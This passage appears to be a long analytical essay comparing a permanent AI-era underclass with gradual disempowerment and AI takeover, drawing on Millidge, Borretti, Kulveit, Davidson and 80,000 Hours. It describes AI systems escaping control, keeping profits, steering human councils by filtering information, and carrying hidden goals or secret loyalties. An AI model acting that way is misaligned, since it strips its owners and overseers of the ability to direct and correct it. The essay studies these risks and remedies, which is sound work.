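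The critic thinks such an agreement would be fairly easy because only a few governments and companies will lead in AI, they will deal with one another repeatedly, and none of their leaders wants to lose control. But the critic also says it might fail because hundreds of officials, executives and owners might have to agree, and some might refuse to deal with people they regard as wicked. Two countries might also each want proof that the other's AI would keep its promises. Each would then have to let the other's AI inspect its own, but neither would trust the other's AI with its secrets.

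One of the paper's co-authors adds that the parties might want an agreement but disagree about how to divide its benefits. A leader might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders accepted such deals, even rivals who cared about the more distant future might have to do the same to avoid falling behind.

The critic argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a takeover or a coup, because slow change should give people time to react and they will understand the problem much better once it has begun. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice many small reductions in human control until they had already given up their authority. It also notes that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which makes it difficult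 to detect.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a government whose AI systems direct money towards whatever attracts the most attention. Emergencies draw budgets and experts away from prevention, human officials seem slow, and the government delegates more to AI. As officials decide less, they lose the ability to judge AI's decisions, and in the model this loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions, and reserving some attention for important problems, delays this to 25 to 35 years. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on real governments. The more useful point is that a right of appeal does little good if nobody still knows enough to use it well.

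The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that AI keeps advancing and spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it, including Kulveit and colleagues', for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed many people, those people would keep some implicit control. If it stopped after AI could do most jobs, people could still gradually lose control as firms and governments adopted the existing technology.

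### Would losing control be a bad thing?

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that it might be good, from an impartial point of view, for humans to lose power peacefully and gradually. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. A related argument is that well-aligned AI might govern much better than selfish and short-sighted humans, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

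The comparison with the aristocracy is only partly reassuring. Aristocrats lost power to other humans, who could enjoy it, and they could still vote and earn a living afterward. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might flourish under benevolent AI, or might willingly leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy successors. It fears that people could instead hand over control unintentionally, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience. Delegating decisions is much less risky if people can later take back control, which they could not do in the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

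### What might prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics, so that governments can notice a decline in human influence early. Researchers would need to distinguish AI that helps people do their work from AI that displaces their influence, and to look for points after which lost influence is very hard to recover. Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, and social norms could encourage people to keep making decisions for themselves.

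Other proposals would give people more power to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest stronger democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individuals' interests while keeping pace with other AI. They also call for research on how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests, since aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough. Sahoo goes further and would accept some inefficiency. He would protect budgets for long-term problems and require officials to deliberate over important decisions themselves, so that they keep practising the judgement they need to overrule a machine.

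Many of these measures are weakened by competition, which is also what makes the problem hard. A country that requires slow human decisions may fall behind one that does not, so oversight may need international agreement. AI delegates would reduce this disadvantage, but only if they were truthful and loyal to the people they represented. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, finds no good solution among the existing proposals. In the longer version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

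## Whether owning capital would protect anyone

If people in general can lose control of the economy, the rich can lose it too, but the permanent underclass story assumes that anyone who owns enough capital when wages collapse will stay rich and in charge. Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI will make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued nearly the opposite in 2024, and the discussion of Laine's essay prompted him to repost his own on the forum LessWrong as *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*.

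Millidge expects the human share of the economy to shrink towards zero even if humans own all the capital at the start, nobody uses violence and the law continues to protect property.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class owned most of the capital in almost every society and usually controlled its politics. Within 100 to 200 years, these landowners had become minor or irrelevant, in many countries without a revolution. This happened even though canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, which seemed to leave landowners well placed to dominate the new economy. Millidge thinks people living off an AI economy would be in the same position as those landowners.

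The landowners declined partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. A field's yield varied little, and landowners knew how to judge it. A cotton mill was riskier but could earn far more, and its owner could use the profits to build a second one. Industrialists who began with a small loan overtook families who had owned land for centuries. In an AI economy, the most valuable capital might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of. Someone who owns houses and shares in old companies would have to sell them in time to buy the new kind of capital.

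The usual defence against this risk is an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies. But these funds mostly hold large companies already listed on a stock exchange, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Founders who need little outside money can keep most of their shares. A commenter on Laine's essay pointed out that Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips and data centres, yet fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

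That example also shows a limit to Millidge's argument. AI companies have needed a lot of money from outside investors, some of them listed companies. Trammell and Patel note that Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so anyone with a fund that holds Microsoft indirectly owns a small part of OpenAI. If AI later let founders build huge companies with hardly any outside money, ordinary investors would find it much harder to own a share of them.

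Owners also lose value because they don't know what their property is worth to the people who use it. Suppose a data centre owner rents identical machines to two firms for $100 a day each. One firm earns $120 a day from its machine and the other earns $400, but the owner can't tell which one earns more, so the firms keep $20 and $300. A medieval landlord had less of this problem. He knew roughly what a field would produce, and his tenants had few other ways to live, so he could set a rent that took nearly all they had to spare. Millidge expects an AI economy to be much harder for owners to understand, which would leave more of the gains with the firms that rent from them. If AI systems ran those firms and could keep the profits, they would build up capital of their own.

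Finally, owners have little control over the companies they invest in. Managers know the business and work on it every day, while a shareholder with stakes in 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster and coordinate better than the shareholders. Humans could then lose practical control well before they lost most of their shares.

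Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another reader replied that this counts only the survivors. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the 18th century, about 2 per cent of its population, and very few people now live off inherited estates. A class can lose its dominance while some of its families stay rich, so both points can be true. Millidge thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than it was to be a powerful lord several hundred years ago. He predicts relative disempowerment, and he expects many people to live far better than they do now.

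### How quickly ownership could leak away

Millidge argues that owners must capture all the value that growth creates, because even a 1 per cent leak to newcomers would eventually leave them with almost nothing. Suppose people own everything at first, and 1 per cent of what they own passes to AI systems in each round of growth, where a round is roughly the time new industries take to displace old ones. After n rounds, the human share is 0.99^n, which reaches one half after about 69 rounds, or almost seven centuries at ten years a round. Faster growth would shorten each round, and if 10 per cent passed to AI systems each time, the share would halve in fewer than 7 rounds.

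This calculation assumes that people never regain the ownership they lose. But they could regain some by taxing AI systems' holdings or by selling goods and services to AI systems. Suppose 1 per cent of human holdings still passes to AI systems in each round, but 0.5 per cent of AI systems' holdings returns to people. The human share, h, stops changing when the two flows are equal, at 0.01h = 0.005(1 − h), which gives h = 1/3.

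| Share of human holdings that leaks out each round | Share of AI holdings that returns each round | Rounds until humans own half | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 69 | Zero |
| 10% | None | Fewer than 7 | Zero |
| 1% | 0.5% | 92 | One third |
| 1% | 2% | They always own more than half | Two thirds |

A modest return flow therefore changes Millidge's conclusion. A third of a very large economy could make everyone rich, although AI systems would own most of the capital.

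Millidge's argument is also weaker if the leak affects only newly created wealth. Suppose the economy doubles in each round, and people lose 1 per cent of the growth on their own capital. Their share then falls by only half a per cent per round and takes about 138 doublings to halve. By then the economy would be more than 10^41 times its original size, so a leak that small can be ignored.

But Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value that growth creates. If people lost half the growth on their capital to AI systems each time the economy doubled, their share of the economy would halve in about two and a half doublings. After ten doublings, they would own less than 6 per cent of the economy, though they would be about 58 times as rich as when they started. The outcome depends on how much of the growth they would lose, which nobody can measure yet.

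Even a brief leak of capital to AI systems could matter. Suppose they acquired 1 per cent of all capital and nothing more leaked. If all capital earned 20 per cent a year, and people spent half their returns and reinvested the rest while AI systems reinvested everything, AI systems would own half of all capital after about 53 years. The same compounding widens gaps between human families, but AI systems would have no household expenses to reduce what they could reinvest.

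### Would AI systems own anything?

The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people, who could own property and leave it to their children. AI systems currently have no legal property rights, as another commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out, so whatever today's owners lose must go to other humans, such as the founders of new companies. This would hurt the present rich but preserve social mobility, because people without capital could still acquire some. Most of Millidge's evidence from the Industrial Revolution shows that an owning class can lose its place, but not that humans as a whole would.

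Trammell and Patel expect people to own the AI systems that start companies, which would end this turnover. Millidge instead expects AI systems to keep some of what they create. Which of these happens depends more on law and alignment than on economics.

If alignment worked very well, owners would also be much safer than the aristocrats were. One reply to Millidge describes an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the complete loyalty of the same share of industrialists and workers. Their managers would have no interests of their own, and their advisers would know as much as anybody else's. According to the reply, people would then probably keep most of the capital even if some unaligned AI systems also competed.

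Preventing AI systems from owning property may be difficult. Zvi argues that they would find it very difficult to operate and trade without any property, but that they would end up with all the capital if they could own it. An AI system could instead spend a company's money without owning it, as an employee can. That protects the company's owner only if she can still check the accounts and dismiss the system. Otherwise the system could control the money indefinitely, even though she still owned it.

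Millidge proposes preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He thinks firms have little reason to build such systems. A commenter objected that companies will build AI that can pursue long-term goals, because employees who can do so are worth more. But a company that wants an AI system to run a mine for ten years doesn't want it to keep the profits. Human ownership would be reasonably safe if developers could build AI that can pursue long-term goals but can't keep what it earns.

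### Why would a state need the rich?

Owners could also lose everything at once. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti assumes full automation, asks who would still be necessary, and argues that billionaires would be no safer than anyone else.

Workers would become unnecessary first. The government would tax the automated economy and pay them enough welfare to live on, but they would have no way to rise. The small class of shareholders above them would do no useful work either, because AI would run their companies. The old aristocracy at least supplied army officers, but AI would also plan and fight the wars. Shareholders would own "pieces of paper" that entitle them to profits only while the state enforces their claims.

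Borretti then imagines a war in which the government wants the owners' factories. The owners sue, so the government arrests them and takes their shares. By the next morning, generals and members of Congress make up the board of the arms company Raytheon. The AI system running the company is aligned, so it obeys them and goes back to building missiles.

Governments today have a strong reason not to seize property. Suppose an industry produces 100 units a year and pays 30 in tax. If the government seizes it and the best managers and engineers leave, output might fall to 25, which is less than the government collected in tax. If obedient AI does all the work, output stays at 100, and the government gains 70. Borretti argues that automation would remove the economic penalty for seizing property, which has protected owners more than the law has.

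Officials are the last to be replaced. A government that waits for human decisions reacts more slowly in a war than one that doesn't, so competition pushes people out of government too. Borretti expects humans to end up as the machines' pets, perhaps comfortable but with no say in what happens to them.

Some evidence suggests that states already have considerable power over AI companies. After the American government placed a supply-chain restriction on Anthropic, Patel wrote that the government had much more leverage than people realised. It controls permits for the power stations that data centres need, enforces competition law and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. But confiscating a whole industry would take far more power than making business difficult for one company.

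Borretti's argument depends on the claim that the rich have little political power of their own, which he admits he probably can't prove in one essay. Rich people finance campaigns and own newspapers, and they could use that influence to secure their position long before any war. Some of them might even control the government that seizes everyone else's property. He also allows that a mixed economy of humans and AI might be more productive than a fully automated one, in which case the state would still need some people.

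Other critics of the underclass story cite ancient Rome. Senators in the western empire bought out many of their poorer neighbours or put them in debt, and later emperors bound tenant farmers to the land. The senators had created something close to a permanent underclass, but they did not stay in control of it. They depended on soldiers they did not command, and by the eighth century new military elites ruled almost everywhere in the old western empire. Some senatorial families survived by joining them. Owners who relied on AI to guard their property would have a similar weakness.

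Wealth can also make its owner a target. When the general Sulla took power in Rome in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies, had them killed and took their estates. A new ruler who feared rivals would have more reason to go after a billionaire than someone with little wealth. A lucrative AI job is therefore an unreliable way to escape the underclass. Savings would still help in many futures, but they can't guarantee that anyone will enforce the owner's claims.

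### What might restrain the state

Property law has survived revolutions, industrialisation and the end of empires, which is some reason to expect it to survive AI, but particular kinds of property have often disappeared. Singer's *Living Property* (2025) describes how American courts and legislatures of the founding era thought property law should change in the light of "reason and common sense". They rejected remnants of feudalism such as quit-rents, which were fixed yearly payments to a landlord, and primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherited the land. Property law could likewise survive AI without protecting a claim to half the world's robots. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities still governed by the property law of 2025.

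The writer Guive Assadi is more confident. In *The case for AI property rights*, he points out that the other 49 American states could easily defeat Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He thinks they refrain mainly because a total seizure would destroy trust in everybody's property. When the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921, economic activity collapsed. Even conquerors have often left some property alone. After the British conquered India, some royal houses there kept their lands until 1948.

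These examples don't answer Borretti, because they come from economies that needed people's cooperation. Russian peasants stopped growing surplus food when soldiers kept taking it, but an obedient machine would keep producing. Assadi proposes giving AI systems property of their own. A system that owned property would have a reason to defend property in general, since its own might be seized next. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a related case that contract and property rights would let humans and AI systems gain more from trade than from conflict. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AI systems will want to buy human labour, which full automation makes doubtful.

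Assadi's argument works only if there are many AI systems that can't easily combine against people. If one system overtook everybody else, no one could threaten it. He puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent, although he calls the evidence weak. Slower progress would give AI systems time to become part of the existing economy and rely on its laws. Even then, owners' safety would depend on everyone expecting everyone else to show restraint. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* considers a similar arrangement, in which rich robot-owners cooperate only with those who give money to the public, and warns that a shock could upset it.

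Giving AI systems property would make a sudden seizure less likely, but it would also create the gradual loss that Millidge fears. People might keep everything they legally own while their share of the economy shrank, unless taxes or ownership rules returned some of it.

Other countries might deter a government from seizing property. Owners of automated factories could build the next ones almost anywhere, and few would choose a country with a record of confiscation. The threat of losing their investment is strongest in peacetime, when governments can plan for the future. In Borretti's war, a government that expected to lose would seize the factories already within its borders. States could agree to respect one another's investors, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement in an emergency.

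Owners' protection would also depend on how the AI systems were designed. If a system obeys whoever the official register names as its owner, a government can take it over by changing the register. If it keeps obeying its original owner, it could resist, but few governments would allow private citizens to have such systems. A system built to uphold the law might refuse an illegal seizure but comply with a tax that parliament had passed. This design would be best for owners who want protection from confiscation but accept democratic taxation, provided the government could not rewrite the law at will.

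Owners are permanently secure only if AI systems hand over what they earn and the state keeps enforcing the claims of people it no longer needs. Millidge doubts the first condition, and Borretti doubts the second. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance of holding and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 49 per cent. The prediction of a permanent ruling class of owners therefore depends on several assumptions, as does the prediction of a permanent underclass.

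If a government confiscated the owners' companies, everyone else might gain or lose, depending on whom the government answered to. If it answered to voters, it could use the companies to pay for a decent income and a share of ownership for everyone, and there would then be no underclass. If it answered only to a few officials, or to the AI systems that advised them, the former owners would join the people who already had nothing.

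## How the two risks differ, overlap and cause each other

After a confiscation like the one Borretti imagines, voters, a few officials or nobody might end up in charge of the machines. These outcomes differ in whether humans direct the systems that run the economy and the state and, if they do, whether many people share that power or only a few.

| | Widely shared | In a few hands |
|---|---|---|
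| Humans direct the systems | Democratic control, with neither risk | Oligarchy, which can keep everyone else in a permanent underclass |
| Humans do not direct the systems | Loss of control, with income and legal rights still spread widely | Loss of control, with property still in a few hands |

In the bottom row, humans direct nothing and have no real power to share, so the columns there describe only income, property and legal rights. The table also sorts outcomes by power, regardless of comfort. If an oligarchy let its subjects buy shares and start companies, they would have no say in government but would not be an underclass.

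### Four test cases

Suppose twenty people own every important AI system, and the systems do exactly what their owners want. If the owners also prevent everyone else from acquiring capital, the result is a permanent underclass without loss of control. Someone outside the group might not notice the difference, since she can't change the economy whether twenty people run it or nobody does. This oligarchy could turn into loss of control when the owners die. 80,000 Hours' career profile *Extreme power concentration* points out that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death. No living person could then correct the AI systems, even though none of them had disobeyed an order.

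Suppose everyone receives an equal and generous dividend from an economy that nobody can redirect. This is loss of control without an underclass, because no class of people stands above the rest. If a factory poisons a river, everyone who lives beside it can afford to move, but no owner, court or minister can make the factory stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this case less clear-cut by describing how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI systems directly. If the factory stopped whenever residents complained, they would still have much of the benefit of control. But they couldn't force it to stop if it ignored their next complaint, and they couldn't defend their dividend.

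Shareholders whose AI managers make every real decision look like an oligarchy, but they have lost control too. If everyone else owns nothing, both risks have come true. The only difference between these shareholders and an ordinary investor who never attends a meeting is that their orders would not be followed, which can be very hard to tell from outside. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a nine-member council oversees American AI. A company called Apex holds three of the seats, and its systems also draft most of the proposals, assess the options and filter what the other members read. By 2035, the council's decisions follow the wishes of a few executives, while the other members still believe they are governing. If the systems later stopped following the executives' wishes too, the council's meetings would look the same.

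Poor, jobless voters who can still change the law belong in the safe corner of the table, even though they might be hungry. They can vote themselves an income and a share of the machines, so they are not a permanent underclass. Their safety depends heavily on how fast the economy changes. 80,000 Hours warns that election cycles could become too slow to have much influence, and an economy that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold between elections held four years apart. Voters have lost control if they can pass laws but nobody can make the AI companies obey them.

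### Comparing the risks

| | Permanent underclass | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | Owners of AI and the officials who command it | AI-run institutions, after an early period when some people gain | AI systems |
| Is misaligned AI necessary? | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Speed | Years to generations, or days if it begins with a coup | Probably years to decades | Usually quick |
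| Can people reverse it? | Yes, while they can still vote or rebel effectively | Less and less as they lose skills and influence | Probably not |
| Who is harmed | People without capital | Nearly everyone, eventually including owners | Everyone |
| Could humanity die out? | Not from inequality alone | Yes, in the extreme case | Yes |

The sharpest difference between the risks is that a permanent underclass could form even if AI is aligned. According to the forum essay *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, extreme concentration of power doesn't require bad intentions either. The head of an AI company could want a good future and make a series of reasonable decisions, yet help concentrate so much power that he could no longer bring that future about.

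A sudden seizure of power works in much the same way whether AI or people end up in charge. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 overview of the problem on LessWrong, quotes Tom Davidson's comparison of an AI takeover with an AI-enabled coup. In both, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power for itself or for the small group that controls it. AI that refused to help anyone seize power would prevent both, but AI that merely obeyed its operator would prevent only the takeover and would make the coup easier.

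Gradual disempowerment overlaps with the underclass in a different way, because lost wages can be part of how it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its model, AI displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive and lose their autonomy. Much of the remedy would therefore be to meet people's needs after AI had spread. This is sensible but incomplete, since people with generous dividends could still be unable to redirect the economy.

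It is harder to judge how permanent an oligarchy would be. With an automated economy and army, it would have little to fear from strikes or uprisings, and 80,000 Hours points out that if it ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies either. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes structural entrenchment in its definition of the problem. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated power alone does not show that disempowerment would be permanent. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Oligarchs can also quarrel, lose interest or change their minds, a weakness that an AI takeover may lack.

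Inequality alone would not cause extinction, because even oligarchs who let everyone else starve would presumably keep themselves alive. But Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, notes that some people may not care about human extinction as such. Sun told Qureshi about a man at a conference who worried that after AGI "the monkeys [humans] are still running the show". She doesn't think this view is common in AI companies. A few people holding it would hardly matter in a democracy, but an oligarch who held it could hand everything over to AI.

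### Would a lasting oligarchy be an existential catastrophe?

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without anyone dying. He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

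A lasting oligarchy meets this description only if nobody can ever undo it and life under it is terrible. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A worldwide regime like theirs would clearly qualify if it never ended, but an oligarchy in which everyone else owned a moon would not. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that even a very rich underclass would suffer a serious loss, because resources would buy years of life and someone with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. That is a strong complaint about fairness, but even the shorter life would be very long and have a great deal of value.

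The hard cases are comfortable societies that can never improve. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A small ruling group might never question its own views, while a freer society would have more disagreement and experiment. Whether such a society destroys humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves distinguishes definitions based on lost potential from those based on lost expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by probability.

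Suppose a free future would be worth 100, a future under the oligarchy would be worth 10, and people have a 5 per cent chance of overthrowing the oligarchy and reaching the free future. The expected value has fallen from 100 to 14.5, which looks catastrophic. But if potential means the value of the best future still open, potential is still 100.

Loss of control is not automatically an existential catastrophe either. Ord uses "humanity" to mean more than our species, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he did not mean to exclude the value of successors to Homo sapiens. Leaving the future to worthy AI successors might therefore preserve much of what he wants to protect.

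### How each risk could cause the other

People who have lost their leverage can't insist on safety. Sun told Qureshi that most factories had unions when they automated in the twentieth century. Companies met with union leaders, presented the machines as a way to reduce accidents and tied wage rises to higher productivity. Most office workers today have no organisation that could negotiate about AI in this way. Sun thinks this is why anger about AI comes out in protests against data centres and occasionally in violence, such as the petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house.

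Her reporting also contains evidence against this. Between her visits to Washington in February and March, policymakers went from dismissing AI systems as "stochastic parrots" to urgently looking for ideas, because their constituents were worried. Voters evidently still have some influence. The danger comes later, when governments may no longer depend on taxes from voters' work.

Steven Adler told Sun that fear of the underclass also draws people into the AI race, although she found that optimism and a belief that the technology is inevitable motivate them too. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* adds that people who expect AGI to freeze everyone's wealth have reason to gamble, cut corners and fight safety measures that would delay their gains. Suppose a six-month delay would lower the risk of disaster from 5 to 4 per cent, but would also create a 50 per cent chance that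 a rival makes an engineer's shares worthless. If she thinks those shares are her family's only lasting security, she may oppose a delay that nearly everyone else would want. The post doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, but the AI 2040 team recognises a similar danger, that people would compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce the risk.

A few owners could also remove safeguards that a larger group would have kept. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might drop any limits on their power that became inconvenient. If a company can skip a safety test only when five independent bodies agree, and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree about 0.2 per cent of the time. A single owner with the same inclination would skip the test 30 per cent of the time. Real bodies are less independent, because the same lobbyists can persuade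 several of them, so the gap would be smaller.

Loss of control can also cause economic disempowerment. An AI system that escaped control might earn or steal money and use it to rent computers, hire people and pay for political campaigns. If many systems did so, people would lose part of the economy through the kind of leak that Millidge describes. Those with no savings would suffer first, because they could least afford to bid against machines for land and energy. If the leak continued, the underclass would eventually include everyone, even the owners.

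Each risk can also reduce the other. A would-be dictator who suspects that his AI is misaligned may not dare to use it, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, it might turn on him. Progress on alignment would remove that fear. Rulers who fear losing power to AI may also have good reason to fund safety research, even if they care nothing for the people they govern.

### When remedies conflict

Putting all advanced AI development into one closely guarded project would remove the pressure from rivals to neglect safety and make it harder for terrorists to get help with biological weapons. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the profile on power concentration, reports that some people argue concentration is good because it is the only way to stop an AI takeover, but calls such arguments "galaxy-brained".

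One drawback of centralisation is that whoever runs the project could dominate everyone else. 80,000 Hours adds that if companies or countries expect a single winner, they may race more recklessly to become it, which would undo some of the safety that centralisation was supposed to provide. Government supervision helps only in part, because it makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

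Giving many groups access to powerful AI narrows the gap between the leading developer and everyone else, but increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. If five groups could each build a dangerous system without the others' consent, and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of skipping the safety test, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one would skip it. Requiring all five to agree before any of them built such a system would protect people, because any group could refuse.

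Wider access might not equalise power very much. The LessWrong map points out that anyone can copy a published model, but running AI on a large scale still requires chips and data centres that a few companies supply. Publishing a dangerous model could therefore help a small group of terrorists, who need to run only a few copies, more than it helps a poor country trying to compete with the United States.

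*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold its users to account and contest their decisions. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Sharing it with these bodies would let more people check a developer without giving every potential terrorist access. A legislature might still struggle to use its access if only the developer's staff understood the system.

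Other measures reduce both risks. An audit for hidden goals in an AI system could find goals that emerged by accident in training or a secret loyalty that an executive inserted. The LessWrong map suggests building AI systems with different allegiances so that they check one another. This would work against a coup only if the systems did not join forces, and against a takeover only if they did not share a flaw.

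### Which risk deserves priority?

Davidson compares takeover by AI with takeover by a person or small group, and leans towards thinking the human version would be worse. He expects AI systems on average to live up to human moral standards better than people do, because developers reward them for being kind and honest, while evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people. But a fair comparison includes only the AI systems and people that seize power. If an AI system did so, its training in obedience would have failed, though it might still have decent values. A person who did so would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic.

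Davidson's strongest counterargument is that developers may train future systems with much less effort on rewarding kindness and much more on rewarding success at automated tasks such as programming. An AI system trained that way might use the future for something almost worthless to people. His note, which he describes as rough, compares how bad the two outcomes would be, not how likely they are. If an AI takeover were three times as likely, a human takeover would have to be three times as bad to pose an equal danger. The human tyrant he considers is also much worse than an oligarchy that pays everyone a comfortable income, so we can't conclude from his comparison that a permanent underclass in general deserves priority.

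In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the author and lawyer Matthew Butterick also puts political and economic damage first. He argues that it deserves more attention because it could happen even if AI worked as intended and nobody meant any harm. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously. But even without a malfunction, an irreversible oligarchy requires voters, courts and rival elites to fail for a very long time.

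People who worry most about loss of control doubt that the distribution of wealth will matter much in the end. *On owning galaxies*, a response to people who expect their OpenAI shares to buy them planets, says that believing property rights will survive superhuman AI shows a "huge lack of imagination". Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, thinks that worried engineers are wasting an extraordinary opportunity. If the next few years are their last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to influence what happens to humanity, and he would rather people spent those years trying to do that.

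Even some opponents of inequality rank the outcomes in this order. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* rejects a permanent underclass as unacceptable, yet places the rich but unequal future that contains one between the 95th and 99th percentiles of how well things might go.

A smaller danger can deserve more new researchers and money than a larger one if almost nobody is working on it and the extra effort would achieve something. 80,000 Hours still rates AI takeover as the top problem, but it knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration. As of September 2025, it had found one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million. It also admits that nobody yet knows what works.

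The order of events matters too, because AI systems that escape control first would decide who gets what, while a few people who seize power first would decide how much risk everyone else must bear. Sun told Qureshi that AI safety researchers disagree about whether public anger at AI companies distracts from the greatest dangers. She sees a real risk of misdirected effort, but thinks a broad political movement could coexist with precise policymaking.

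*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the two risks as connected parts of one problem and blames an economy that rewards competition, profit and speed. It also cites research suggesting that AI misinformation weakens institutions, which then become worse at overseeing safety. This argument helps explain why both risks could grow together, but it is less helpful for deciding which to tackle first. Changing the economic system would not remove either risk, because a state monopoly with no interest in profit could still lose control of its AI or use it against its citizens.

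## Taxes on capital, AI and inheritance

Most proposals for preventing a permanent underclass keep the machines privately owned and change what governments tax. Governments might have to change this anyway to keep paying for schools and hospitals, because they now collect much of their revenue from wages. Suppose wages are 60 per cent of a country's income and the government taxes them at 30 per cent. The other 40 per cent is income from capital, which the government taxes at 15 per cent. It collects 24 per cent of national income in total. If wages fall to 20 per cent of national income, the same rates raise only 18 per cent. The government would have to raise the rate on capital income to 22.5 per cent to collect 24 per cent again.

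That would pay only for the services the country already had. Replacing half of the lost wages as well would take another 20 per cent of national income and raise the tax rate on capital to 47.5 per cent. Growth would help, since 18 per cent of an economy that has grown by a third is as much money as 24 per cent of the old one. But more people would also need support.

Higher taxes on the remaining wages couldn't fill the gap. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) reproduces a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)). α is capital's share of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxable pay shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum drops from 46 to 18 per cent of national income as wages fall from 60 to 20 per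 cent of national income. The government would have to tax wages at 91 per cent to collect that 18 per cent.

So taxes on capital would have to raise more revenue. In the example, they end up providing three quarters of the government's revenue, which is the kind of dependence that worries Drago and Laine.

### Who really pays a tax on capital income

A tax on capital income takes part of people's dividends, interest, rents and profits. It reaches owners directly, but it makes saving less attractive. In the mid-1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing capital income. Judd's result was especially surprising because it held even for a government that cared only about workers who owned nothing.

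Suppose savers insist on earning 5 per cent a year after tax. If the government takes 20 per cent of the return, machines have to earn 6.25 per cent before tax, or nobody will pay for new ones. People therefore build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn 6.25 per cent. Each worker then has less equipment, produces less and earns less. The table shows the long-run result in a simple economy where the capital share stays constant and machines never wear out.

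| Capital share | Fall in wages | Workers' loss, as a share of original output | Tax revenue, as a share of original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 11% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 59% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

In both cases, workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

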